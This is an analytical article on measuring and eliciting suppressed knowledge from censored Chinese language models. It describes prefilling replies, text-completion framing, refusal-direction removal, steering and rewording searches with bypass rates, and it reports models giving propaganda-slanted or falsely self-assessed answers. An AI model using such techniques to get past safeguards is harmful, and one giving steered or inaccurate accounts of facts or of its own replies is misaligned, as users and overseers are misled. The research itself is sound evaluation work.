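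OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the Great Leap Forward, Falun Gong, Taiwan, COVID and Xi Jinping. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, used 10 to tune their methods and tested on the other 90.

GPT-4.1 scored false answers 0, refusals 50 and accurate answers 100. A question that Qwen3-32B always refused therefore scored 50 and tended to be dropped in favour of questions that the model answered falsely. The researchers preferred questions that it answered sometimes falsely and sometimes truthfully. They expected that removing the model's tendency to refuse would end most of the censorship on questions it always refused, but they didn't test this. Their results mainly concern subjects on which a model gives a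 false account, and provide much less evidence about those it won't discuss at all.

The reference facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers consider uncensored on these subjects. It answered each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked them. Only claims that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers were kept, which left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question.

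One question is about what led to the detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in late 2008. The facts for it include that he helped draft Charter 08 and that Charter 77, a Czechoslovak manifesto, inspired that document. A model is unlikely to guess the second fact, so stating it is good evidence of knowledge. But models did all the checking that the paper describes, so an error shared by the OpenAI and Google models would count as a fact.

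### One reply or ten

Each tested model answered each question ten times. Gemini first checked whether a reply was a complete refusal. If not, it gave the reply an honesty score from 0 to 100 and marked each reference fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted. Despite its name, the honesty score measures accuracy and completeness, so a model that never learned the facts would also score low.

The single-reply measures show what a user would get by asking once. The pooled measures combine the ten replies to each question. A fact counts as recovered if the replies mention it correctly more often than they contradict it.

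Pooling can reveal knowledge that rarely comes up, since a fact that a model mentions in 10% of its replies has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten replies. It also gives some protection against lucky guesses, because a model that gets a date right twice and wrong eight times gets no credit.

One reply from Qwen3-32B to a plain question mentioned 45% of the reference facts on average, and ten replies together mentioned 69%. Simply repeating the question therefore recovered much of the information, though mixed with falsehoods.

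### What each method recovered

The researchers compared asking the questions directly with several ways of eliciting answers. The simplest was a system prompt that told the model to be honest or to act as a neutral encyclopedia. In another, they wrote the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. For text completion, they dropped the chat format and gave the model a document to continue, in which a censored AI avoids the question and an "unbiased AI" is about to answer it. They also placed 16 unrelated questions, with the model's own correct answers, before the sensitive one.

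Other methods changed the model. Earlier research had found a pattern in a model's internal numbers, called a direction, that is linked to refusing harmful requests. Casademunt and colleagues used versions of the two Qwen models from which other developers had erased this pattern. They also tried steering, adding a pattern linked to truthful statements to the model's internal numbers as it writes.

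Finally, they trained the models further on conversations about other subjects, in which a user asks whether the previous reply was honest and the model answers truthfully, admitting it if the reply was misleading.

The table shows pooled results for Qwen3-32B and a smaller relative, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The remaining facts in each case never came up.

| Method | 32B: facts recovered (%) | 32B: contradicted (%) | 8B: facts recovered (%) | 8B: contradicted (%) |
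|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Honesty instruction | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Reply started for the model | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Training on honesty data | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Plain text completion | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
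| Unrelated examples first | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain question | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

The smaller model improved the most, from 26% of the facts to 73% after honesty training. The training data didn't cover the censored subjects, and Qwen3-32B, rather than a Western model, wrote the model's side of the conversations, so the facts must already have been in the smaller model.

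The reason the training worked is less clear. Further training on ordinary instructions and answers, not aimed at honesty, also made Qwen3-32B more truthful. When the researchers replaced those answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that the original answers may have moved the model towards non-Chinese values. Such a shift could change which account of an event the model gives, but it couldn't supply the details.

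Instructions to be honest barely helped the smaller model, so a model that gives false answers even when told to be truthful may still contain the correct information. When the researchers had the models continue the user's side of the conversation instead of their own, the share of recovered facts fell to 53.6% for the larger model and 18.4% for the smaller.

Plain text completion produced notably longer replies than the other ways of starting the text, which gave the models more room to mention facts. But length can't be the whole explanation, because longer replies also leave more room for errors, and the models contradicted far fewer facts.

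No method removed all the falsehoods, and the smaller model still contradicted a fifth of the reference facts after honesty training. The results don't show whether the smaller model scored lower because of stronger censorship or less general ability. The comparison with GPT-4.1-mini doesn't resolve this, because the reference facts came from that model's own answers, which gave it an advantage.

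Removing the refusal direction from the smaller model cut refusals from 17.6% of replies to 0.6%, but the share of replies that contradicted at least one reference fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. Many of the replies that replaced refusals were probably false in some way, so a count of refusals alone can be misleading.

### The same questions for larger models

Casademunt and colleagues then tried the two methods that had worked best without access to the weights on three much larger models: DeepSeek-R1-0528 (the May 2025 version of R1), MiniMax-M2.5 from the Chinese company MiniMax, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The table again gives pooled results.

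| Model | Recovered: plain (%) | Recovered: text completion (%) | Recovered: examples first (%) | Contradicted: plain (%) | Contradicted: text completion (%) | Contradicted: examples first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 | 30.8 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 7.2 | 20.1 |

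This is the strongest published evidence that censorship can leave knowledge almost intact. When the examples came first, R1 recovered 92% of the facts, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 97.8%. The researchers selected the questions based on Qwen3-32B's failures, not R1's, so the selection can't explain R1's poor result on the plain questions.

A user who asks only once still gets fewer of the facts. With the examples first, a single reply from R1 mentioned 74% of the facts, up from 15%, but 13% of its replies still contradicted at least one. Qwen3.5 improved least. Even in the pooled results, it still contradicted a fifth of the facts with the examples.

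### Recognising a false reply

The researchers also asked the two smaller Qwen models about their own earlier replies. In one version, they presented a reply as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. In the other, they asked the model straight after its reply whether it had written anything inaccurate or biased.

The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model flags false replies and how often it accepts true ones. Guessing gives 50%.

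| Judge and question | Qwen3-32B's replies (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B's replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| Same model, reply presented as another's | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| Same model, asked about its own last reply | 75.3 | 34.4 |

Both models usually identified their own false replies as false when the replies appeared to be someone else's. This suggests that the models had information that contradicted what they had written. When the researchers asked the smaller model about its own last reply, it did worse than guessing, reporting errors in 52% of its true replies but only 21% of its false ones. Asking a model whether it has been truthful may therefore reveal very little.

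A model can recognise a false reply without knowing the correct one. A passage that praises the government's protection of Uyghur culture reads like propaganda, so a model could mark it as unreliable for its tone alone. The test was also easier than normal use, because the researchers left out replies on which their accuracy measures disagreed.

### Making R1 reason

The plain completions and earlier examples used long prompts, but a much smaller intervention works on R1. R1's censored replies have an empty reasoning trace, so Naseh and colleagues started the trace with a few ordinary introductory words, the kind R1 often begins with when the subject isn't sensitive. If R1 still didn't reason, they repeated the words. Two repetitions were enough for most prompts.

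This produced a reasoning trace and a full answer for 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. Of the 215 failures, 13 were plain refusals. In the other 202, R1 reasoned at length and then refused or gave a template answer, much as QwQ did with Tiananmen.

The 97.86% is a bypass rate, and the researchers didn't check the answers against known facts. They compared 600 of them with answers from R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version of R1. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 63%. The comparison shows which answer a judge preferred, but both could be wrong. Nearly 90% of the prompts came from Reddit and Twitter posts, where people often ask for an opinion, so many may have no single correct answer.

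The results for R1-0528 make it likely that most of R1's full answers drew on real knowledge, but R1-0528 is a later version of the model and was tested with a different method. A steered answer would also have counted as a success if R1 had reasoned before giving it.

### Is the empty trace a cause or a sign?

If starting the reasoning ends the censorship, the missing reasoning might be its cause. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They first collected 300 of its replies, half of them refusals, and checked how well an empty reasoning trace predicted a refusal.

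An empty trace accompanied 96% of the refusals (recall 0.96), but only 60% of the replies with an empty trace were refusals (precision 0.60). These figures imply that about 96 of the 150 other replies also had an empty trace. Some of these were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer replies that followed the Chinese government's position.

An empty trace is therefore a better sign of censorship in general than of refusal, but it also occurs without censorship. Webster's test of R1 counted every reply without a trace as censored, so it may have included some uncensored replies.

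Rager and colleagues then took 100 harmless prompts that the model normally answers and forced the trace to be empty. The model refused only three, including a question about types of tea and where they come from, so leaving out the reasoning is not enough to cause a refusal.

An empty reasoning trace may still have a small effect. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured "Sorry" over "Okay" as the first word of its answer, both with its normal reasoning and with an empty trace. The preference was 3.43 times as large with the empty trace, which they take as evidence that it pushes the model towards refusing. But this ratio is hard to interpret without the two values behind it. If the model favoured "Okay" both times, as it might with harmless questions, a ratio above 1 would mean that the empty trace made refusal less likely.

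Both results could be explained if R1 has learned a fixed sequence, in which a sensitive question leads it to close the trace without reasoning and then give a stock reply. An empty trace would not lead to a stock reply on a question about tea, because R1 has none for that topic. Making R1 reason about a question on Taiwan would interrupt the sequence before the stock reply begins. The empty trace would then be a step in the censorship, triggered by the sensitive question. This remains a hypothesis because the two experiments used different models.

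Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found the same pattern in three smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models on R1's output. The models left their reasoning trace empty on 60% to 75% of politically sensitive prompts, but on no more than about 5% of harmful or harmless ones. The trace was empty in nearly all their refusals on sensitive subjects. In 33% to 44% of all replies to sensitive prompts, the trace was empty but the model didn't refuse, and these replies often followed the government's position.

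Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the same series of models, with rates of 0.3% or less. Cyberey and Evans used different prompts, taken from Webster's set, and many of those are harmful in any country. A line break may matter just as much as the choice of prompts. DeepSeek recommends starting the model's output with the marker that opens the trace, followed by a line break, to ensure that it reasons. Cyberey and Evans ended their prompts with only the marker. If Naseh and colleagues included the line break, it may have removed most of the censorship they were trying to measure.

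### Changing the signals inside the model

All these methods change either the model's input text or its training. Researchers can also change the numbers the model computes as it processes a question, without adding any information about the subject. If the model then answers accurately, it must already have had the facts.

The probes described earlier showed that models represent political sensitivity internally. To find a direction for it, Frank averaged a model's internal numbers over 24 sensitive prompts, did the same for 24 controls and took the difference. He then weakened that direction at a chosen layer:

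h′ = h − α(h · v̂)v̂

Here h is the list of internal numbers, v̂ is the political direction scaled to length 1, and h · v̂ measures how strongly the direction is present in h. If α is 1, the formula removes the direction exactly. Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B, which reverse the direction. Refusals disappeared at an α of 8, which makes h · v̂ seven times as large as before, with the opposite sign.

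Frank reports that removing the direction produced accurate answers in three of the four models he tried: GLM-4, the small DeepSeek model trained on R1's output, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The table gives their combined results, with 32 replies in each condition.

| Replies (%) | Before | After removing the political direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9 | 53.1 |
| Partly accurate | 15.6 | 21.9 |
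| Evasive, in line with the official account | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Invented or otherwise wrong | 15.6 | 12.5 |

The share of accurate replies rose as expected, but only from 15 in 32 to 17 in 32. These models had refused only 4% to 10% of the questions before the intervention, so there was little censorship to remove, and one of them isn't from a Chinese company. The result shows that the intervention did little damage to what the models knew, but it hardly tests whether the intervention can uncover censored facts.

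The method failed on Qwen3-8B, which is the better test because it refused more. The model stopped refusing but invented its answers, describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the Party in the 1950s. Frank reports that 72% of replies were invented. In his breakdown of 96 replies, 39% described the wrong event and 20% gave the wrong date, so the 72% apparently also includes the 14% that went off topic entirely. Another 19% were incoherent, and only 1% were accurate.

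Frank's explanation is that the model stores its knowledge of an event together with the signal that the event is sensitive, so removing the signal damages the knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the intervention was too strong, since he pooled replies from all five values of α, including the highest, at which the model's text began to break down. Either way, Qwen3-8B may have had knowledge of Tiananmen that the method stopped it from using, so the inventions don't show that it had none.

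Frank also compared the political direction with the one for refusing harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B the two were almost unrelated, with a cosine of about 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. So it is surprising that removing the refusal direction helped Qwen3-32B so much in the study by Casademunt and colleagues. One reason could be that the developers who removed the direction also gave the models some light further training to repair any damage. Since ordinary training made Qwen3-32B more truthful on its own, the repair training may explain part of the improvement.

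Cyberey and Evans controlled the strength of their intervention more finely by first setting the signal to a neutral value, then adding a chosen amount in either direction. One of their signals separated refusing from complying, and shifting it toward complying sharply reduced refusals. They measured this mostly on general safety tests, so the result doesn't show much about political censorship.

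Their other signal distinguished cases where a model skipped its reasoning from cases where it reasoned normally. When they pushed one of the small DeepSeek models towards reasoning, it listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square killings are taboo in China, including government censorship. The prompt mentioned the taboo but didn't include any reasons for it.

The Taiwan example is more doubtful. Without steering, the model skipped its reasoning and defended the principle that Taiwan is part of China. With moderate steering, it reasoned and called the question complex. With steering three times as strong, it described Taiwan as an independent nation. Taiwan's status is disputed, so it isn't obvious which reply reflects what the model has actually stored. Stronger steering changed the model's position as well as its willingness to discuss the subject, much as the patriot role did for models that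 chose between American and Chinese interpretations.

### Reading an invented answer

Frank's Qwen3-8B result would look like a success in a test that counted only refusals. After the intervention, none of the 96 replies was a refusal and one was evasive, but only about one was accurate. Story and role-play prompts can produce the same misleading result. Reports of a bypass rate should therefore also give the share of censored questions that get an accurate answer.

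It is harder to infer what a model knows from a wrong answer than from a correct one. If a model correctly describes Charter 08's debt to Charter 77 when nothing in the prompt hinted at it, the fact was in its weights. If it gets the charter's origins wrong, it may never have learned them, or it may have learned a false account from its training text. Post-training may instead have taught it to give a false answer, or the way the question was asked may have disrupted its recall.

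Repeating the question can narrow this down. A model that is guessing will probably give different wrong dates across replies, while one that has learned a false account will tend to repeat it. If the repeated account matches official statements, the model learned it in training, but repetition can't show whether from the bulk text or from post-training. Qwen3-32B's occasional correct answers among many false ones suggest a third case, in which the model has learned both accounts and usually gives the official one.

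A control topic of similar obscurity also helps. If a model invents details in 30% of its replies about little-known dissidents in China and in 30% of its replies about little-known trade unionists in Belgium, the inventions probably reflect thin knowledge of minor figures. If the Belgian rate is only 5%, either the training text on Chinese dissidents was poorer or post-training distorted what the model learned, and the natural next step is to try a second method of elicitation. Honesty training recovered 73% of the facts from Qwen3-VL-8B, which showed that the model had already learned most of them, although honesty instructions had recovered almost nothing extra.

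## Does an answer in place of a refusal mean less censorship?

A test that counts only refusals treats any other reply to an indirect prompt as a success, even if the answer is steered. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, a forum post about the Chinese Communist Party's influence on models, quotes replies from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A count of refusals would mark the first reply as censored, since it told the user to observe the law and ask questions in a civilised manner, but not the second, which called the "Uighur issue" in Xinjiang "an outright lie by people with bad intentions".

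Most steered answers are less blunt. China Media Project asked R1 in Chinese how many schoolchildren died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. R1's answer praised the government's relief work and described the official statistics as rigorously compiled, but gave no number. The model's reasoning trace included an official estimate of about 5,000, a note that other groups disputed it, and a mention of the need to avoid "negative comments about the government".

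### What disappears between the reasoning and the answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for such gaps on a larger scale in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that censors have removed from the Chinese internet. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask R1 to comment in Chinese on each topic as a social issue in China. For comparison, they asked about 20 topics unconnected to China, such as the 9/11 attacks and internet censorship in Iran.

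Only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%) got no answer, because the interface returned an error or the reply was blank. For every other topic, the reasoning trace contained at least one word from the prompt's topic. But for 72 topics (11%), the final answer contained none of these words. R1 had reasoned about the topic and then apparently written about something else. Counting these answers as censored raises the censorship rate from about 2% to 13%. None of the 20 comparison topics produced either kind of failure.

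Most of the 72 cases involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. The method is crude and can err both ways. The researchers would count an answer that discussed a protest frankly without repeating its name as suppressed, but not one that praised stability in Xinjiang, because it keeps the word "Xinjiang".

They also gave each trace to DeepSeek's V3 and treated the result as the answer that R1's reasoning should have led to. V3's versions often contained words that R1's real answers lacked. These included "transparency", "fact" and "suggestion" for topics about particular events, and "government" and "people" for broader topics. R1's real answers to the broader topics more often used "innovation" and "enhance", both common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

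Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that R1 removes the language of accountability and adds propaganda. But the words that disappeared most often included "comment", "objective" and "dimension", which look like planning notes. If a trace includes a plan for an objective answer that covers several dimensions, V3 may repeat those words because they were in its prompt, while R1's answer would not need them. V3 is also censored, so its output is a poor guide to what an uncensored answer would contain. The 72 off-topic answers are therefore better evidence than the word lists.

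### Three generations of Qwen

If developers are replacing refusals with steered answers, newer models will look less censored in any test that counts refusals. Frank argues that this has happened in the Qwen family. He had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score each model's replies to his 16 Chinese questions from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (pure propaganda), and left refusals out of the average.

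According to his abstract, refusals dropped to zero across three generations while steering rose to its maximum. In his table, refusals rose before they fell. Qwen2.5-7B refused one question, Qwen3-8B refused four, and the two Qwen3.5 models refused none. Even the final zero is debatable, because two of Qwen3.5-9B's replies were short stock passages that Gemini also tagged as similar to refusals. If those count, Qwen3.5-9B refused two questions, one more than Qwen2.5-7B.

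Steering did rise, from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5.00, but it started close to the maximum, so the figures mainly show that Qwen models already steered heavily in 2024. That June, the software developer Willison (2024) passed on similar findings about the older Qwen 2 on his blog. The model refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English, but some of its replies were indignant nationalist propaganda.

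Frank's scores also show that models with the same number of refusals can differ widely in their other replies. Qwen3-8B, Zhipu's GLM-Z1 and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini each refused four of the 16 questions, but their steering scores were 4.83, 3.75 and 1.83. All the models scored about 1 on the parallel questions, but these exist only in English, so the comparison changes the language as well as the subject.

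### Replies read by people

Frank also had people read 128 Chinese replies from four models. A reply could belong to more than one category, so the rows can add up to more than 100%. The last column gives Gemini's steering scores from the separate test above.

| Model | Propaganda (%) | Evasion (%) | Accurate (%) | Wrong facts (%) | Refusal (%) | Steering score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
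| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 0 | 4.33 |
| Small DeepSeek model trained on R1's output | 78 | 41 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 3.54 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9 | 59 | 34 | 19 | 0 | 1.83 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 3 | 88 | 0 | 12 | 1.08 |

GLM-4-9B would be the most censored of the four models if judged by refusals alone, but it was by far the most accurate. Qwen2.5-7B never refused, but only one of its 32 replies was accurate.

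The sample is smaller than it looks. Frank's totals imply that half of the 128 replies came from control runs, in which he had removed an unrelated signal from the model, so each model answered 16 questions twice rather than 32 different ones. Removing the signal didn't change the amount of propaganda, which appeared in 29 of 64 replies in both cases.

Two readers agreed perfectly on refusals and well on propaganda (kappa 0.79), but much less on evasion (0.40). Frank's automatic count recorded four refusals by Phi-4-mini on the 16 Chinese questions, while the readers found none in the model's 32 replies. Unless the runs differed, the automatic count probably included some evasive answers.

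Gemini's steering scores have a similar weakness. In a different set of 96 replies, Gemini classified 43 as evasive in a way that fit the official account, but a human reader agreed on only 14. The reader judged about half of the other 29 partly factual and about a fifth fully accurate. Gemini may therefore have scored some vague or incomplete answers too high on steering.

Still, Gemini's scores put the four models in the table in the same order as the readers' propaganda figures. This supports using the scores to rank models that differ widely, but it doesn't validate the small rise from 4.83 to 5.00. Frank acknowledges that nobody has checked Qwen3.5's perfect score against human judgements.

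### The same change in descriptions of photographs

A much larger test of the Qwen family used models that process images as well as text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 200 images on ten politically sensitive subjects, including Tibet, Taiwan and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They tested seven Chinese models and two from elsewhere, in Chinese and English, running each prompt three times. These and some further prompts produced 21,708 replies.

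Most prompts asked the model to describe a picture. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged each reply on several measures, including whether it refused, whether it contained a list of expected facts without errors, and whether it advanced the government's official narrative. The last measure, which the researchers call state-aligned framing, corresponds closely to a steered answer. In one example, a model described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride".

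The table shows both studies' results for the Qwen family. Only the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights appears in both.

| Qwen generation | Refusals in 16 replies (Frank) | Steering score, 1–5 (Frank) | Refused, % (Yang and colleagues) | Steered, % (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not tested | not tested | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 4.33 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.83 | 2.0 | 21.4 |
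| 3.5 | 0 | 5.00 | 4.6 | 33.0 |

Steering rose with every generation in both studies, but refusals didn't fall steadily in either. In the image study, they fell for three generations and then more than doubled. The rise in steering is therefore the firmer finding. Steering also rose much more in the image study than in Frank's, probably because a neutral request to describe a photograph leaves more room for an increase than a provocative question in Chinese.

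The cause of the rise is uncertain. The newer models differ in size, and the last has a different architecture. The median reply also grew from 203 characters in the first generation to 806 in the last, which leaves more room for official phrases. Newer models may recognise more of the people pictured, and a model can't slant what it says about someone it doesn't recognise. Chinese rules that push developers to make models answer rather than refuse could also have contributed.

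The newest Qwen models still refuse some requests. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3.8 Max refused 70.8% of English requests for help with lawful political activity in China, compared with 12.5% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. The type of task may matter, because a model can replace a frank history of Xinjiang with the official one but has no official version of a protest plan to offer.

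### Who can spot a steered answer?

Yang and colleagues also tried to detect censorship by searching for typical refusal phrases. This found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the steered answers. *Refusal Steering* (2025), a study of how to control refusals from inside a model, concludes that such searches fail on current Chinese models because these models change the subject, leave things out or repeat official narratives. It uses a language model to judge the answers instead.

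But model judges make mistakes in both directions. Frank's judge flagged too many replies, while the judges in the image study flagged too few. Three human experts read 200 of the replies, and Claude missed 56% of those that at least two experts considered steered. GPT-5.5, which judged the whole set as a check, missed 54%. Claude raised only three false alarms and GPT-5.5 only one. The true rates of steering are therefore probably higher than those in the table, although any two experts agreed on steering only 65% of the time. Judges in different studies may err in different directions, so each study needs its own human check.

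A steered answer also doesn't prove that a developer trained the model to censor. The two non-Chinese models in the image study gave steered answers to 1.6% of the English prompts and 6.4% of the Chinese ones. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Testers should therefore ask reference models the same questions in the same language before attributing the slant to censorship.

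### One set of replies, two verdicts

The image study included something close to an indirect prompt. For 52 subjects, the researchers either named the subject and asked the model to introduce it, or showed a picture and asked for a description. The model refused in 25.0% of replies when given the name and 1.4% when shown the picture. Steered answers also fell, from 36.5% to 9.8%.

The picture avoided the censorship largely because the models talked about something else. Some models probably didn't recognise the subject, and describing a photograph doesn't require giving its history. The picture seems to get past most of the censorship if either measure is counted alone, but the share of replies that were complete and correct also fell, from 14.0% to 5.6%.

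The following invented example shows how this affects a judgement about depth. A tester asks a model 100 times whether soldiers shot protesters in Beijing in June 1989. It refuses 80 times, gives the official account without the shootings 10 times and answers accurately 10 times. The tester then asks for the same information indirectly, as a text for a museum display, and gets these 100 replies:

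| Reply to the indirect prompt | Number | Scored by refusal | Scored by facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 10 | Censored | Censored |
| Gives the official account and omits the shootings | 55 | Uncensored | Censored |
| Mentions the shootings but calls the reports doubtful | 15 | Uncensored | Depends on the rule |
| States that soldiers shot protesters | 20 | Uncensored | Uncensored |

If the tester counts every reply that isn't a refusal as uncensored, the uncensored share rises from 20% to 90% when the wording changes, and the censorship seems shallow. The share rises only from 10% to 20% if the tester counts only factually accurate replies. If the same museum prompt about a matched control, such as Bloody Sunday, gets 85 accurate replies, most of the censorship remains and the tester would call it deep.

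Both verdicts describe something real. The refusals were shallow, but the official account behind them held.

The scoring rule also matters. If the grader only checks whether the shootings appear, the 15 doubtful replies count as accurate and the accurate share is 35%. China Media Project found a real example of a doubtful reply in a version of DeepSeek's model that outside developers had modified to remove its censorship. Asked in English how many people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese, the model said 50% to 60% and then questioned how reliable such surveys were. It raised no such doubts when it gave a percentage for people in the UK who identify as Scottish. Graders should therefore score the facts and the slant separately.

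### Which earlier results count only refusals?

Several of the results described so far can't distinguish a frank answer from a steered one:

- Webster's 85% censorship rate for R1 and the 97.86% bypass rate that Naseh and colleagues achieved by starting R1's reasoning both depend on whether R1 reasoned before it answered. A one-sided answer with a full trace counts as uncensored.
- The susceptibility scores and the kitten dilemma in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* sort replies by how completely the model refused. The "full answers" could include propaganda.
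- Frank's cipher test, and his experiments with switching off parts of a model, mostly count refusals.

This kind of bypass rate is best read as an upper limit on the share of questions that got an uncensored answer. The true share could be much lower, since Casademunt and colleagues found that a small Qwen model gave more false replies as it refused less.

This problem is less likely to affect the refusal rates that Liu and colleagues report, because they asked for help rather than facts and counted evasive replies separately. Two other studies look beyond refusals. Noels and colleagues also measure omissions. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text, with 91% accuracy, and applied it to what the models wrote. Neither study tested whether an indirect prompt changes the result.

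## What do the results show about how the censorship was trained in?

A bypass rate describes how a model behaves, but some testers also use it to judge how the developer made the model. Webster, for example, took the ease of getting past R1's censorship as a sign that DeepSeek had made "no substantial effort" to shape the model below the surface.

But shallow censorship doesn't necessarily mean the developer put little work into it, because more work might not have made it harder to bypass. To judge whether it would have, testers need to know how often carefully trained refusals fail on the same prompts.

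### Do other refusals hold up better?

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals often fail too. According to Rager and colleagues, researchers found in 2024 that a model would often comply if the user wrote the first words of its reply. Researchers came to describe safety training as only a few tokens deep (a token is a word or part of a word) because it mainly changed how a reply began. One remedy, called backtracking, trains the model to use a special signal to discard an unsafe reply it has started.

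Naseh and colleagues wrote the start of R1's reasoning for it, which ended the censorship for nearly all the prompts they tried. This technique exploits much the same weakness, and it would probably have worked on many models whose developers had worked hard to train refusals.

Liu and colleagues provide the best comparison across developers. The political requests in their automated search came from a separate set of 144 requests, most of them asking for help with abuses of power such as rigging an election or planning a coup. They did not include questions about censored history or the petitions and strikes of the main experiment. The bypass rate is the share of initially refused requests for which the search found a wording that worked. The refusal rates come from the 58 political requests and 58 equally harmful unpolitical ones described earlier, all in English.

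| Model | Political requests refused (%) | Unpolitical requests refused (%) | Political bypass rate, English (%) | Chinese (%) | French (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 94.8 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7 | 100.0 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9 | 98.2 | 8.3 | 31.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7 | 84.2 | 15.6 | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 96.6 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
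| DeepSeek | 79.3 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 57.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 38.5 | 50.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 77.1 |

GPT-4o had a higher bypass rate than three of the four Chinese models, which suggests that a high rate isn't a reliable sign of minimal effort. Claude and Gemini had low rates, so refusals can be made harder to bypass.

DeepSeek's bypass rate was 87.5% in English but only 26.6% in French. The company probably didn't work hardest on its French refusals. The rate covers only requests that the model refused at first, and these differ between languages, so the French figure may reflect a smaller set of especially firm refusals. Either way, the same model's refusals can appear weak or firm depending on the language of the test.

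A fairer test of effort would use the same method, on the same model, for censored political questions and for harmful unpolitical requests, which developers everywhere train models to refuse. If the model answers both equally often, its political censorship is no weaker than its other refusals. Liu and colleagues made only part of this comparison. The Chinese models refused every harmful unpolitical request when asked directly, but the search for rewordings covered only political questions. Liu and colleagues describe weak refusals as "a general property of model alignment", which is plausible, but they would need to run the search on the unpolitical requests to show it.

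Political refusals and refusals of harmful requests may also work differently inside a model. Frank found that the internal directions for political sensitivity and for refusing harmful requests were almost unrelated in Qwen3-8B. They were also unrelated in models from two other developers, but nearly the same (a cosine of 0.93) in the early layers of a model from a fourth. If the two directions are separate, post-training could have made one kind of refusal much more robust than the other.

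### How much a successful bypass should change your mind

A successful bypass can reveal little about how thoroughly a model was trained to censor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tester considers minimal and thorough training equally likely, and that an indirect prompt gets past minimal training with probability 0.9 and past thorough training with probability 0.6. A successful bypass then raises the probability of minimal training only from 0.5 to 0.6.

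Imagine 100 models of each kind. The prompt works on 90 of the minimally trained models and 60 of the thoroughly trained ones. If it works on the model in front of the tester, the probability that its training was minimal is:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

If the prompt fails, the probability that the training was thorough is:

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%

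A success raises a tester's confidence that the training was minimal only from 50% to 60%, while a failure raises their confidence that it went deeper from 50% to 80%. Failures are more informative because they are rare with minimal training, but Webster doesn't report failure rates.

Five independent successes with these probabilities would raise the chance of minimal training to about 88%. But a story, a role and a hypothetical may all work because the model doesn't have to speak in its own voice, in which case together they provide little more evidence than one success.

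Comparing political refusals with refusals of dangerous, non-political requests improves the estimate because it replaces the guess of 0.6 with a measurement. If the same method gets past 85% of a model's refusals of dangerous requests, which the developer presumably trained it thoroughly to refuse, a success on a political question raises the probability of minimal training only to 51%. If the method gets past 20% of them, the probability rises to 82%.

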